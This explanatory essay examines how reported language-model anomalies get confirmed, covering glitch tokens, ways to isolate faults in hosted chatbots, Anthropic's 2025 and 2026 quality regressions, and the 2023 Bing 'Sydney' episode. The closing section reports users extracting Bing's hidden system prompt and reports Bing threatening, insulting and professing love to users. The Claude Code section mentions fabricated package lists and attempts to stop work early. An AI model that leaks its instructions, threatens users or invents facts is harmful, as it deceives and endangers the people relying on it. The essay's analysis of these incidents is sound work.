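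Tracing the strings to their sources supported the first half of the explanation. A LessWrong reader found " SolidGoldMagikarp", " TheNitromeFan" and several others in a GitHub file listing the most active members of r/counting, a Reddit community that counts toward infinity, one number per comment. Willison, in *Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior for the string " davidjl"*, reports that the top member, davidjl123, had 163,477 posts. "PsyNetMessage" appears in logs of the game Rocket League, and ten tokens came from Kerbal Space Program. Three come from the Japanese for "thirty-one", the name of an ice-cream chain that had once sponsored a dungeon in the mobile game Puzzle & Dragons. The finders could not tell where one string of question marks and hyphens, which had led GPT-3 to insult Watkins, came from.

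A string's origin explains why it became a token, but doesn't show that the model rarely saw it during training. OpenAI had not published its training text, so a LessWrong user counted tokens in OpenWebText, a public imitation of the text used for GPT-2. According to *Glitch Token Catalog*, the rarest tokens overlapped heavily with the published list of glitch tokens, and most of the rare ones that the user tried glitched. The token "@#&" appeared in 25 of 20,610 files. There were exceptions, and OpenWebText can't confirm what the original text contained.

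ChatGPT rendered " TheNitromeFan" as "182" and " Smartstocks" as "406", and a reader suggested that it treated these names as numbers because numbers had surrounded them on r/counting. If that is right, the names had appeared a few times in the model's training data and it had learned a little from them, so "under-trained" describes these tokens better than "untrained".

### Checking the cause in other models

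Land and Bartolo (2024) turned this explanation into a general search method in *Fishing for Magikarp*. Training often includes weight decay, which pulls a model's weights slightly toward zero at every step. Tokens that occur in the text keep having their embeddings corrected, while the embeddings of absent tokens only shrink, so a very short embedding suggests that its token rarely or never appeared in training. Some models, including GPT-2, use the same embeddings to read tokens and to choose the next one. In these models, the embeddings of absent tokens all drift in a similar direction, so Land and Bartolo measured how close each token's embedding was to those of tokens known to be unused.

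These measurements only identify candidates. Land and Bartolo tested the most suspicious 2% of the vocabulary by trying to make the model output each token, using three prompts that strongly encouraged repetition (one describes a device that repeats its input exactly and gives many examples). They counted a token as confirmed if its probability stayed below 1% on all three prompts. This strict rule misses some tokens that can still cause trouble in normal use.

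Land and Bartolo could check the method properly on OLMo because its developers release the training data. The measurements closely followed how often each token occurred in that data, from the rarest to the most common. When they prompted the model with all 49,575 testable tokens, 191 met the 1% rule. The 993 tokens they had selected using the weights, 2% of those tested, included 175 of the 191, or 92%.

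Better evidence about the cause comes from models that share a tokenizer but not their training text:

| Model | Tokenizer | Confirmed tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | GPT-2's own | 67 of 999 tested |
| GPT-J 6B | GPT-2's, with other training text | 200 of 999 |
| Phi-2 | GPT-2's, with other training text | 103 of 999 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | Made from the model's own training text | 10 of 993 |
| OLMo v1.7 7B | GPT-NeoX's, with other training text | 178 of 993 |

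(OLMo's count ranges from 175 to 179, depending on the measurement used.) For both tokenizers, models that borrowed the tokenizer have more dead tokens, as the explanation predicts. " SolidGoldMagikarp" itself met the rule in GPT-J and Phi-2 but not in GPT-2. The comparison isn't a controlled experiment, because the models also differ in size and training method, which affect the count too. Gemma 2B had 3,161 confirmed tokens and Gemma 7B only 800, although both use the same vocabulary. Still, it would be hard to explain the table by a defect specific to OpenAI.

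Confirmed tokens typically made up 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary across all the models examined. The 133 "truly weird" tokens of 2023 made up 0.26% of their vocabulary, so two quite different methods gave similar proportions.

Some of these tokens are by-products of byte-pair encoding rather than of text that somebody left out. The algorithm keeps the pieces it joins into longer tokens, so " TheNitrome" stayed in the vocabulary after " TheNitromeFan" had replaced it in nearly all its uses. The same process probably produced "ysics". The "truly weird" and "merely confused" tokens therefore partly share an origin, which is another reason the line between them is blurred.

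### After the patch

LessWrong's *Glitch Tokens* page dates the first post to February 5, 2023. On February 14, Rumbelow and Watkins added a note that OpenAI appeared to have patched ChatGPT. Anyone who read about the strings in March and tried them in ChatGPT would probably have seen nothing wrong.

Failing to reproduce the behavior in March was no evidence either way, because the patched ChatGPT would have repeated " SolidGoldMagikarp" correctly whether or not the old one had ever answered "distribute". A late test is useful only on a system that the patch did not reach. The note mentioned one such system, GPT-3, which still behaved very strangely in OpenAI's test page for developers. Open access to GPT-3 was also ending by January 2024, when Watkins published a post subtitled "The final days of open GPT-3 research". Anyone can still download and test GPT-J.

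The patch had not removed the cause either. Willison recorded that in June 2023 GPT-4 was still turning " davidjl" into "jndl" or "JDL". Land and Bartolo later gave commercial models a list of passwords made from suspect tokens and asked them to reformat it without changing a character. Every OpenAI model older than GPT-4o garbled many of the passwords. GPT-4o's new tokenizer introduced new glitch tokens, some apparently from Chinese advertisements. A new tokenizer therefore requires a new list of glitch tokens, which the same method can produce.

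### Glitch tokens in 2025 and 2026

With open-weight models, one person can now repeat most of the original search quickly. In January 2025 a LessWrong user published *Anomalous Tokens in DeepSeek-V3 and r1*, a catalog from about a day of experiments on two large Chinese models. Willison (2025) quotes the basic test, in which the user tells the model to repeat a token and nothing else. DeepSeek interpreted the token " Nameeee" sometimes as an emoji and sometimes as a mathematical expression.

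In *What GPT-OSS leaks about OpenAI's training data*, Finke (2025) examined the embeddings of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss for signs of what the company had trained it on. Finke counted about 936 very short embeddings and inferred that their tokens had probably not occurred in training. Readers objected that an embedding's length depends on several things, and that developers often exempt embeddings from weight decay. The objection is fair, and it is why Land and Bartolo also prompt the model. Strange weights can also come from text that occurred too often, which is how *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) explains suspicious groups of words in a small Qwen model.

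*GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) is the most extensive recent count, covering the full vocabularies of ten open-weight models. A token failed if the model could not repeat it, spell it and count its characters. Between 12% and 20% of each vocabulary failed. In Llama 3.1 8B that was 22,026 tokens, about 40 times the 556 that Land and Bartolo had confirmed in Llama 3 8B, which has a vocabulary of the same size. The count is higher because the tests are broader, not because glitch tokens have become 40 times as common. Models often miscount letters in ordinary words, so the tests catch many failures that the finders of 2023 would have called confusion or not noticed.

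Many tokens that meet the wider definition do cause errors in practical tasks, though. Tang and colleagues sampled 2,000 of the failing tokens in each of five models and tested them on three tasks: answering a question about the thing named, copying text, and completing a name in program code. For 70.7% of the tokens, the model failed at least one task. In their example, a model asked about "fortawesome", the name of an icon library, described a game about building forts. When they put a space in the middle of the name, the model described the icon library.

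Their repair also tests where the fault lies. It replaces the bad token's number with the numbers of smaller tokens that spell the same characters, without changing the text or the model. On average, 85% of the failing tokens then passed all three tests. If the model can handle the same characters when they are split into smaller tokens, the trouble must come from the single token and not from the word or its meaning. The repair can't show whether too little training caused the trouble in each of those thousands of cases.

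### Why this flaw was easy to confirm

Tang and colleagues also cite reports about GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5 as signs that the problem persists in the newest models, but the Claude reports, at least, seem to describe something else. In July 2026, users found short texts that made Opus 5 continue writing as if the user's message were an unfinished document. Commenters on *Opus 5 Glitch Text* had uneven success reproducing this. One failed in more than 30 tries on Anthropic's website but succeeded through the API, another saw the behavior about 70% of the time, and a third compared accounts and concluded that some could not produce it at all. The behavior later stopped appearing on the website.

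Austin's Nerdy Things' *I sent Claude Opus 5 "- – -"* reports 1,369 API calls testing a closely related anomaly. Ten identical requests produced replies ranging from 17 to 4,867 tokens. Bare document formatting, such as a section divider, triggered the behavior, and a system prompt describing a conversation with a user stopped it. Such formatting is very common in training text, so too little training on the token is an unlikely cause.

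Glitch tokens were easier to confirm than most anomalies. Each test asked the model to repeat a string, so a program could check the whole vocabulary without anyone arguing over what counted as a failure. The failures were so reliable that a skeptic could reproduce one in one or two attempts, at least until the patch. OpenAI had published the tokenizer, and other organizations had built open-weight models that used it, so outsiders could examine those models' embeddings instead of guessing about them.

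The explanation also showed people where to look for more glitch tokens. After Watkins and Rumbelow linked a group of the tokens to Puzzle & Dragons, they found another, "aterasu", which their screening of all 50,257 tokens had missed. It is a piece of the name of a Japanese sun goddess who appears in the game.

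## Finding whether the fault lies in the model, the service or the user's setup

Unlike the people who studied glitch tokens, someone who sees a strange reply from a hosted chatbot usually can't download the model to examine it. A fault in the user's stored memory, the system prompt, the default settings or a single server can also look like a fault in the model. Users can still narrow down the cause by changing one part at a time and comparing how often the behavior appears.

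### An order of elimination

It makes sense to start with the parts the user controls, since these are the easiest to change. The weights come last because nobody outside the company can swap them in a hosted model.

| Part of the system | Test | What it suggests if the behavior stops |
|---|---|---|
| Memory and instructions | Repeat the prompt on a clean account with no memory or custom instructions | Something the user stored is involved |
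| Harness and system prompt | Send the same messages through the bare API, with no system prompt | The app adds something that matters |
| Settings | Choose the effort level, reasoning mode and temperature by hand | A default has changed or differs between users |
| Staged rollout | Have several people run the prompt on the same day and note their app versions | Only some users have received a change |
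| Servers | Request the same model version from another provider | The fault lies in how one company runs the model |
| Weights | Try an older dated version of the model, or a downloaded copy if one exists | Training introduced the behavior |

Each comparison needs enough attempts on both sides, as with any behavior that appears only some of the time.

Programmers can get the equivalent of a clean account for a coding assistant by running it in an empty folder under a new user profile on their computer, where it finds no instruction files or saved notes. If the behavior stops, they can restore half of the old material and test again. If exactly one of eight stored memories is responsible, three rounds of halving will find it. For a behavior that appears in one reply out of 30, each round takes about 90 attempts.

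A clean setup can also hide a real fault by removing its trigger. One Claude Code bug in 2026 appeared only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, so fresh sessions didn't show it. A new account may also belong to a different rollout group or reach a different server. If the behavior disappears on the clean account, the user should go back to the old one, check that it still occurs there, and remove parts of that setup one at a time.

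The bare API also changes several things at once, since it removes the app's system prompt, tools and memory. If the behavior stops, the harness may be the cause, but the tester still has to find out which part of it matters. This is easiest when users can inspect the harness. In autumn 2025, programmers complained that OpenAI's coding assistant Codex had got worse. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025), written for the Codex team, reported no conclusive large issue, only smaller problems and gradual shifts in behavior. *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, by the user johnzfitch, traces a harness fault, present in released versions since October 1, to a security measure that ran before the main program started. The user published the cause, a way to reproduce the fault and benchmarks on January 8, 2026, and dates the fix to the next day. It is unclear how much of the original complaint this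 explains, but users can evidently still find faults after a company has failed to find a large cause.

Settings should be tested separately because a default can change without the user doing anything. Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* explains that the effort level affects thinking time, how many files Claude reads, how much it verifies, and how far it gets through a task before checking with the user. Two colleagues using the same model can therefore see what looks like a difference in character if one has a lower effort setting.

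Users can best detect a staged rollout by comparing results with other people. Companies often release a change to a small group first, and a user in that group cannot tell from one account whether everyone has it. If the behavior varies with the app version or the account rather than the wording of the prompt, a rollout is a good guess.

The weights become the most likely source only when a behavior appears through several providers, without a system prompt, and in one model version but not its predecessor. The goblin mentions in OpenAI's models came from the weights, although the Nerdy system prompt made them far more frequent.

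### The three Claude bugs of 2025

In early August 2025, some users began to complain that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic opened an investigation late that month and found three bugs, all in the infrastructure that runs the model.

The earliest was a routing error. Anthropic was preparing some servers for a context window of a million tokens (the context window is the amount of text a model can take in at once). From August 5, the error sent some short requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to those servers, which produced worse answers. At first this affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29, Anthropic made a routine change to its load balancing, which spreads requests across servers, and unintentionally sent more requests to the wrong ones. The share peaked at 16% during one hour on August 31. According to Anthropic, about 30% of the Claude Code users who made requests during the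 period had at least one message misrouted.

The bug with the most conspicuous symptom was the faulty configuration that put Thai and Chinese characters into English answers. It began on August 25 and also caused obvious syntax errors in code. It affected Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until August 28 and Sonnet 4 until September 2, when Anthropic reversed the change.

The remaining bug was much harder to detect. Before sampling, the software must find the most probable tokens, and because the model is too large for one chip, it must compare probabilities across many chips. In December 2024 Anthropic had noticed that its software for Google's chips occasionally dropped the most probable token at temperature 0. In the earlier example, "The cat sat on the", this would remove "mat" and make the model write "sofa", a sensible word that nobody would report. The cause was a rounding difference between steps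 that used 16-bit numbers and steps that used 32-bit numbers, which could change which token ranked highest.

Anthropic added a workaround, then replaced it in late August 2025 with what it believed was a proper repair. But the workaround had also been hiding a deeper bug. The software saved time by using an approximate method to find the most probable tokens, which sometimes returned completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model configurations. The bug came and went depending on which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were on. Engineers eventually isolated it in a short piece of code that failed on Google's chips but gave correct results on an ordinary processor. Only the hardware and its compiler differed between the two tests, so the fault had to lie there.

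Anthropic confirmed this bug in Haiku 3.5 and reversed the change for that model on September 4. It did the same for Opus 3 on September 12, after noticing user reports that were consistent with the bug. It also began correcting the routing on September 4 and finished on its own service on September 16.

### How sticky routing made honest users disagree

A skeptical user could have checked the August complaints by sending prompts to Sonnet 4. If every misrouted request had failed visibly, the chance formula shows that the user would have needed 373 independent attempts for a 95% chance of seeing a failure at a misrouting rate of 0.8%, or 18 attempts at the worst hour's rate of 16%. The number of attempts actually needed was higher, because many misrouted requests must have produced answers that were only slightly worse.

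The rate of misrouting varied widely by provider. On Amazon Bedrock, which also sells access to Claude, it peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests, so a tester would have needed 1,663 attempts for a 95% chance of encountering it. On Google's Vertex AI it affected fewer than 0.0004% of requests, which raises the number of attempts to at least about 750,000. The Thai characters never appeared on either platform. A user who saw them on Anthropic's own service but found none in a large number of replies from Bedrock would have had good evidence that the model's weights were not at fault, since both companies were running the same model.

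These calculations assume independent attempts, but sticky routing tended to keep a conversation on the wrong server once it had got there.

If 100 users each sent 20 messages during the worst hour and the system routed every message independently, about 97 users would have at least one message misrouted, and the typical user would have about three. Most would agree that something was slightly wrong. If routing were completely sticky, 16 users would have all 20 messages misrouted and 84 would have none. The overall rate is 16% in both cases, but with sticky routing a minority would find Claude broken, a large majority would find nothing wrong, and both groups would be reporting honestly. Anthropic's routing lay between these extremes.

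Stickiness also makes one person's test unreliable. If a fault affects 16% of attempts, 18 independent attempts have only about a 4% chance of missing it, but 18 messages in one completely sticky conversation have an 84% chance of missing it because they amount to a single attempt. In the other 16% of cases, all 18 replies fail, and the tester may conclude that the service is useless. Testers should therefore open a new conversation for each attempt, spread the attempts over several accounts and networks, and report how many conversations went wrong as well as how many replies. If the failures are concentrated in a few conversations, that is a clue that the fault lies in a server.

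### Why Anthropic's own tests missed the bugs

Anthropic normally checks changes with benchmarks, safety tests and speed measurements. Engineers also try the model themselves and release changes to small "canary" groups first, but none of these checks caught the degradation.

Benchmarks can miss problems that users notice, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. If a bad token briefly sends an answer off course and the model corrects itself, a benchmark that grades only the final answer records a success, even though the user saw the mistake. Anthropic also acknowledged that it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations, in which chance variation can hide a small decline. A test on a correctly configured server also cannot show that the company is sending other users' requests to the wrong server.

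The complaints were confusing because each bug caused different symptoms at different rates on different platforms. Negative reports rose sharply on August 29, the day of the load-balancing change, but staff did not immediately connect the two because the change looked routine. Finding the cause meant comparing users' reports of when answers got worse with the company's knowledge of what it had changed and when.

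Anthropic responded by building evaluations that could more reliably distinguish a working version from a broken one. It also promised to run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve users, and added a check for unexpected characters before each release.

### The Claude Code complaint of April 2026

Users began complaining again the following spring, mainly about Claude Code. On April 2, 2026, Stella Laurenzo, a senior director at the chipmaker AMD, filed issue 42796 in the program's GitHub repository. The issue's title described Claude Code as "unusable for complex engineering tasks with the Feb updates", according to vibecodehq's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse*. She posted as stellaraccident, and PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* reports that people identified her through a LinkedIn post in which she had linked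 to the account. TechRadar's *Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks* quotes her as saying that every senior engineer on her team had similar experiences.

The issue drew on logs of 6,852 sessions and 234,760 tool calls, which are the individual actions, such as reading or editing a file, that the assistant takes. A careful programmer reads the surrounding code before changing it, so the analysis counted how many files Claude read for each edit it made:

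| Period in 2026 | Reads per edit | Edits to files not recently read | Total edits implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 30 to February 12 | 6.6 | 72 (6.2%) | about 1,160 |
| February 13 to March 7 | 2.8 | 3,476 (24.2%) | about 14,400 |
| March 8 to March 23 | 2.0 | 5,028 (33.7%) | about 14,900 |

This complaint was far better than most because it replaced "Claude has got lazy" with a measure that other people could apply to their own logs, and that a program could count without anyone having to judge quality. The user's interruptions of Claude also rose, from 0.9 to 5.9 per thousand tool calls.

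*Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026) contains the full analysis, with a note that Claude had produced it from "my extensive data". The benvanik account belongs to Ben Vanik, who worked with Laurenzo. The 6,852 sessions were therefore one person's work on four projects, and they can show very precisely what happened to Vanik but not how common it was.

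His work also changed during the period. In February he ran one to three sessions at a time on two parts of a project. In early March he ran five to ten or more at a time, across ten projects. Different tasks require different amounts of reading, and the ratio had already fallen from 21.8 in the week of January 26 to 6.3 the following week, before the supposed decline. The good period also has less than a tenth as many edits as either of the later ones. A fairer comparison would have used similar tasks from the same project before and after the supposed decline.

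Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models under complaint, wrote the text. Its closing plea to "give me back my ability to think" is worthless as evidence, for the same reason as any other chatbot's account of itself. Counts from log files can be checked, though nobody seems to have done so thoroughly. According to the analysis, a script flagged Claude 173 times for trying to stop work early or avoid responsibility. The categories add up to 149, however, and the daily counts to 176. The script reportedly flagged nothing before March 8, but Vanik had added each phrase on its list in response to a particular incident, which biases the comparison toward finding more cases in the later period. The fall in reads per edit remains despite these problems, but a reader should recalculate any figure that an argument depends on.

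Few others could run the same comparison. Even Vanik's baseline covered only two weeks, because he had lost his January logs, which covered most of his work. Willison (2025) had warned the previous October that Claude Code deletes its session logs after 30 days by default, and gave the setting that delays this (`cleanupPeriodDays`). A user who had kept the default and read Laurenzo's issue on the day she filed it had logs going back only to March 3, and had to rely on memory for February, the month blamed in the issue's title.

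### What Anthropic's engineer could and could not confirm

The analysis placed much of the blame on a change called thinking redaction, which hid Claude's reasoning from users. In Vanik's logs, the share of reasoning blocks that were hidden rose from 1.5% on March 5 to 58.4% on March 8 and 100% by March 12, as is typical of a staged rollout. Someone had independently reported a decline in quality on March 8.

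Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, replied on April 6 that redaction changed only the display. He said the model was still reasoning on Anthropic's servers, and that anyone who analyzed the stored transcripts would wrongly conclude that it wasn't. The files on a user's disk indeed don't show the reasoning. In *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic*, McCanna describes looking for it in his logs and finding only a 600-character signature, which holds the reasoning encrypted with a key that Anthropic keeps.

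Vanik's figures support Cherny. In 7,146 blocks from before the redaction, the length of the signature closely tracked the length of the visible reasoning (a correlation of 0.971), so the analysis used signatures to estimate the length of the hidden text. The estimate was about 2,200 characters in early February, 720 in late February, 560 in the first days of March, and 600 once all the reasoning was hidden. If the proxy is sound, reasoning had become much shorter before the redaction started and did not shrink further when it arrived. The redaction therefore probably did not cause the complaints that coincided with it.

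Cherny offered two other explanations. On February 9 Opus 4.6 had introduced adaptive thinking, which lets the model decide how long to reason, and in early March Anthropic had lowered the default effort to medium. Laurenzo answered that no combination of effort settings had removed the problem in her team's tests. When someone asked whether any internal changes he knew of could have caused the regression, Cherny replied "Confirmed", meaning that none could have. But a bug that discarded Claude's reasoning was active that day, and Anthropic fixed it four days later. He need not have been lying, because an employee can rule out only the causes the company has discovered so far.

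A more useful exchange took place on Hacker News, where a user gave Anthropic the feedback IDs of five bad sessions to look up. Cherny, posting as bcherny, read all five transcripts and found that every request had used high effort, which ruled out the medium default as the cause of that user's problem. He also noticed that Claude had invented facts, such as a list of software packages, on turns where it had done no reasoning, while turns with deep reasoning were correct. He suspected that adaptive thinking was giving some turns too little reasoning, and suggested a setting that turned adaptive thinking off.

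Both findings came from company records. The effort level of those requests is a fact, but the link between missing reasoning and invention rests on only five transcripts, all chosen because they had gone wrong. The proper test was to switch adaptive thinking off and see whether the inventions stopped, and the results conflicted. The user who had supplied the IDs switched it off and soon posted three more bad sessions, while another commenter said that turning it off made a huge difference. Neither gave a count of successes and failures.

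### The three causes in the April postmortem

On April 23, Anthropic published its postmortem, which blamed three changes. A different test would have exposed each of them:

| Change | Active in 2026 | Test for a user |
|---|---|---|
| Default effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | Set the effort to high and repeat the task |
| Earlier reasoning discarded after an idle hour | March 26 to April 10 | Compare a fresh session with one left idle for over an hour |
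| Word limits in the system prompt | April 16 to April 20 | Run the same tasks through the API with and without the limits |

Anthropic lowered the effort deliberately because, at high effort, Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results on most tasks but was much faster, and it made users' allowances last longer. The company announced the change inside the program, and most users kept the new default. Anthropic later called the change the wrong tradeoff.

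Claude lost its earlier reasoning because of a bug in a change meant to reduce processing. Claude Code normally sends that reasoning back with each request, so that Claude can see why it made its previous edits. To avoid reprocessing the whole conversation every time, Anthropic keeps recent text in a temporary store called a cache and removes it after a period of inactivity. When a user came back after an hour, the system would have to reprocess everything anyway, so Anthropic decided to drop the old reasoning once at that point. The bug made the program keep dropping it at every turn. Claude kept working but increasingly had no record of why it was doing what it did, and users saw forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tool. Each deletion also changed the cached text, so the system had to reprocess more of it. Anthropic believes this explains a separate complaint, that usage allowances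 were running out too fast.

The bug passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of test and daily use by staff. It appeared only in stale sessions, which tests seldom include. An unrelated internal experiment made it harder to reproduce. A change in how the program displayed reasoning also suppressed it in most command-line sessions, even when engineers tested the public version. Finding and confirming the cause took more than a week.

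Besides the 25-word limit between tool calls, the new line in the system prompt capped final answers at 100 words unless the task needed more. Several weeks of testing had found no harm. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a wider set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop. An ordinary user could hardly have measured that, since if a success rate falls from 80% to 77%, a tester needs about 2,900 tasks under each prompt for an 80% chance of a significant result. The users who complained either had tasks that the limits harmed more or were reacting to something else.

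The dates also limit what the postmortem can explain. Vanik's logs end on April 1, so the word limits cannot have affected them, and the reasoning bug was active only in their last week. More than four fifths of the fall in reads per edit, from 6.6 to 2.0, had happened by the second period, and most of that period came before the change in effort on March 4. The ratio was already 2.8 in the week of February 16. The symptoms were of the kind the three causes would produce, as InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* notes, but most of the measured decline came too early for those causes to explain it. Adaptive thinking or Vanik's change of workload might account for the early decline, but Anthropic has not explained it.

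### What users had right

Users were right that Claude Code had got worse, and Anthropic confirmed it for most of the period from March 4 to April 20. Their other claims fared less well:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The decline began in February | Vanik's logs support it, but his work changed too, and the postmortem names no cause before March 4 |
| Hiding the reasoning caused it | Anthropic denied it, and Vanik's estimates of reasoning length support the denial |
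| The model itself got worse | Anthropic denied it and reported that the API was unaffected |
| Claude reasoned less when servers were busy | Anthropic had denied ever lowering quality for this reason, and Vanik's hourly figures do not establish it |
| Anthropic was saving money or computing power | Disputed, and outsiders have no way to settle it |

The claim about busy servers relied on two hours of the day with little data. According to the analysis, reasoning after the redaction was 8.8 times as long in the best hour as in the worst, compared with 2.6 times before. But the best hour, 1 a.m., contained only 13 reasoning blocks, and the next best contained 50. Without those two hours, the ratio is 2.6, the same as before the redaction.

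Other people's measurements did not settle the matter either. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, cites a security executive whose team had found a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code. She also cites tests by the security company Veracode, in which Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of tasks, Opus 4.1 in 51% and Sonnet 4.5 in 50%. The Veracode figures compare different models rather than one model from week to week, and the one-point difference between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.1 does not indicate a collapse.

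The argument about motive continued after the postmortem. Some users felt "gaslit" because Anthropic had at first implied that nothing was wrong. The company told Nolan that demand had stretched its infrastructure, particularly at peak hours, but maintained that the faults had specific technical causes and that it never intentionally degrades its models. Both claims can be true. Lower effort makes answers faster and uses less computing power, so users could not tell from the change alone which benefit mattered more to the people who approved it. They could fairly conclude that Anthropic had knowingly accepted slightly lower quality by default, announced this, and misjudged how much users would mind.

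Some users reported problems that the postmortem did not cover. According to InfoQ, one wrote on Reddit that the word limits were still in the system prompt after Anthropic had announced their removal, and built a script to counter five bad habits at once. InfoQ took the resulting improvement as support for Anthropic's diagnosis. But because the script changed five things together, the improvement might have come from an instruction unrelated to word limits.

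### What open weights make possible

Nobody outside Anthropic could rerun the Claude Code of February 2026 to settle these disputes. With an open-weight model, users can keep the exact version they complained about. Two people can confirm that they have the same weights file by comparing checksums, which are short codes calculated from a file's contents. Users can also keep the system prompt, sampling settings and software version the same, and repeat a test years later.

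Testers with the weights can also read the probabilities. In the example of the cat, a tester who can see only the output needs 299 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing "Thursday" at least once, while someone with the weights can run the model once and read its probability, 0.01. They can also find the probability of a whole sentence by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. Suppose an open-weight model has just finished converting 40 euros. If it gives "The" a probability of 0.05, then "lighthouse" 0.7, and the remaining words a combined 0.95, the sentence will follow in about one reply out of 30. The tester can then change a word of the prompt and see how the probabilities change, without sampling error.

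However, running the model at home introduces other faults. Large models need more memory than most computers have, so people often use quantized copies, which store each weight in fewer bits. A model with 8 billion weights takes up 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and about 4 gigabytes at 4 bits. But a 4-bit number can take only 16 different values. If the available values run from −0.8 to 0.7 in steps of 0.1, a weight of 0.34 becomes 0.3. Billions of such roundings leave most answers intact, but they will change the ranking of some tokens that were almost equally likely. A strange output from a quantized copy is therefore evidence only about that copy until someone has also seen it in the original model.

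The chat template, which places special markers around each message to show where the user's turn ends and the model's begins, can also cause trouble. Developers train a chat model with one particular arrangement of markers. If a program uses a different one, the model may ramble, ignore its instructions or go on to write the user's next message. To check for this, the tester can print the exact tokens that the program sends to the model and compare them with the developer's example.

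Software can also introduce errors when it converts text into tokens, as happened with Meta's Llama 3 in April 2024. Users of llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on personal computers, noticed that the model got simple sums such as 3333 + 777 wrong. Language models often make arithmetic mistakes, but hosted copies of Llama 3 answered correctly when a user who filed a GitHub issue tested them, while the copies in llama.cpp all failed in the same way. An unquantized copy in llama.cpp failed too, so quantization was not the cause. The program was splitting text into different tokens from those used in the model's training, and its developers fixed this within days.

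Companies that host open-weight models can make such mistakes for thousands of customers at once. In August 2025 the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave the same competition mathematics problems to many hosts of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Several scored 93.3%, but Microsoft's Azure scored 80% and CompactifAI, which sells compressed models, scored 36.7%. Microsoft found that Azure had been running an older version of its serving software, which ignored requests for high reasoning effort and used medium instead. To a customer, this would have looked like a weaker model. Anyone reporting an anomaly in an open-weight model should therefore name the host or, if they ran the model themselves, the exact file, its quantization, the program and the template, because the model's name alone does not identify what produced the answer.

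## How a community comes to accept a flaw as real

Nobody outside Microsoft and OpenAI could download the model behind Bing's chatbot, and at first only people admitted from a waitlist could try it. Yet eight days after announcing the new Bing on February 7, 2023, Microsoft publicly conceded that the chatbot sometimes replied in a style the company had not intended. By then, users and journalists had built a case from evidence that varied widely in quality.

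### Sydney, day by day

On February 8 Kevin Liu, a Stanford student, got the chatbot to print what looked like its system prompt. Willison quoted parts of it the next day, including a rule against disclosing the alias "Sydney". The text alone was weak evidence, since chatbots readily make up confidential documents.

On February 9 Marvin von Hagen, a student in Munich with his own access to Bing, obtained the same rules. Willison (2023) reports in *Bing* that several people got effectively the same text by different approaches. This suggests that the text was really in Bing's input, because a model that makes up a document will usually make up a different one when the request changes. Some commenters on LessWrong still had doubts because parts of the leaked text described abilities that Bing could hardly have had. Another commenter answered that the text had come out the same way many times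 and had then changed when Microsoft updated Bing, which fits a system prompt better than something memorized in training.

On February 13 the Reddit user mirobin wrote that Bing became very hostile when it looked up articles about Kevin Liu's leak of its instructions. The post was more useful than another screenshot because it gave other people something to try. Ars Technica, whose article mirobin had used, tried it and confirmed the behavior on February 14. Harrison Dupré's *Bing AI Flies Into Unhinged Rage at Journalist* describes how Bing then became hostile toward the reporter who wrote the Ars Technica articles. When a writer for Tom's Hardware asked about the bad publicity, Bing replied that two people had harmed it and that it would like to sue several publications.

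Also on February 14, Microsoft told The Verge that the leaked rules were genuine. The technology site BGR quotes the company's director of communications, Caitlin Roulston, as calling them "part of an evolving list of controls". Her statement confirmed the leak but not the reports of hostility. Readers could easily take it as confirming both, since von Hagen, for one, had posted screenshots of the rules and of a threat.

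That night Kevin Roose, a columnist for the New York Times, talked to the chatbot for about two hours. It declared its love for him and insisted that he did not love his spouse. His newspaper published the whole transcript, about 10,000 words. Forging it would have put his reputation at risk, and readers could see what he had typed before each strange reply. But he told the podcast host Derek Thompson (2023) that he had started because he was seeing other people's screenshots. Although he had his own conversation with the chatbot, those screenshots had influenced what he expected, which may be why he asked about a "shadow self", Carl Jung's term for the part of a person that holds repressed desires.

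Some attempts to reproduce the behavior failed. Ben Thompson, who writes the newsletter Stratechery, found that repeating other people's prompts never worked. He succeeded only after he began asking Bing about von Hagen, and that took some persistence. He suspected that Microsoft was updating the chatbot, but random sampling could also explain the failures, especially in a conversation where each reply shapes the next.

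### Whether long chats explain the hostility

Microsoft wrote in *The new Bing & Edge*, published late on February 15, that Bing could go wrong in sessions of "15 or more questions". It suggested this happened because very long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and because the model sometimes reflected the user's tone. Microsoft added that the tone problem took a lot of prompting, so most people would not run into it.

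This fits Roose's two hours well, but several other conversations were much shorter:

- An Associated Press reporter found Bing defensive after "just a handful of questions" about its past mistakes, according to NBC DFW's *Bing's AI Chatbot Has Insulted People's Looks and Compared Them to Hitler*.
- In the argument about *Avatar* showtimes, Bing complained that the user was wasting its time in reply to the eighth of the messages that Willison quotes. He quotes only highlights, so the true number may be a little higher.
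- A Reddit user who asked whether Bing remembered their last conversation needed only four messages to reach a reply about feeling "sad and scared".
- Von Hagen got a warning that Bing would report him to the authorities in reply to what seems to have been a single message.

The second reason doesn't fit these cases much better. The *Avatar* user was stubborn but polite, and was right about the date. Von Hagen was more provocative, since he asked Bing whether it cared more about protecting its rules or about not harming him.

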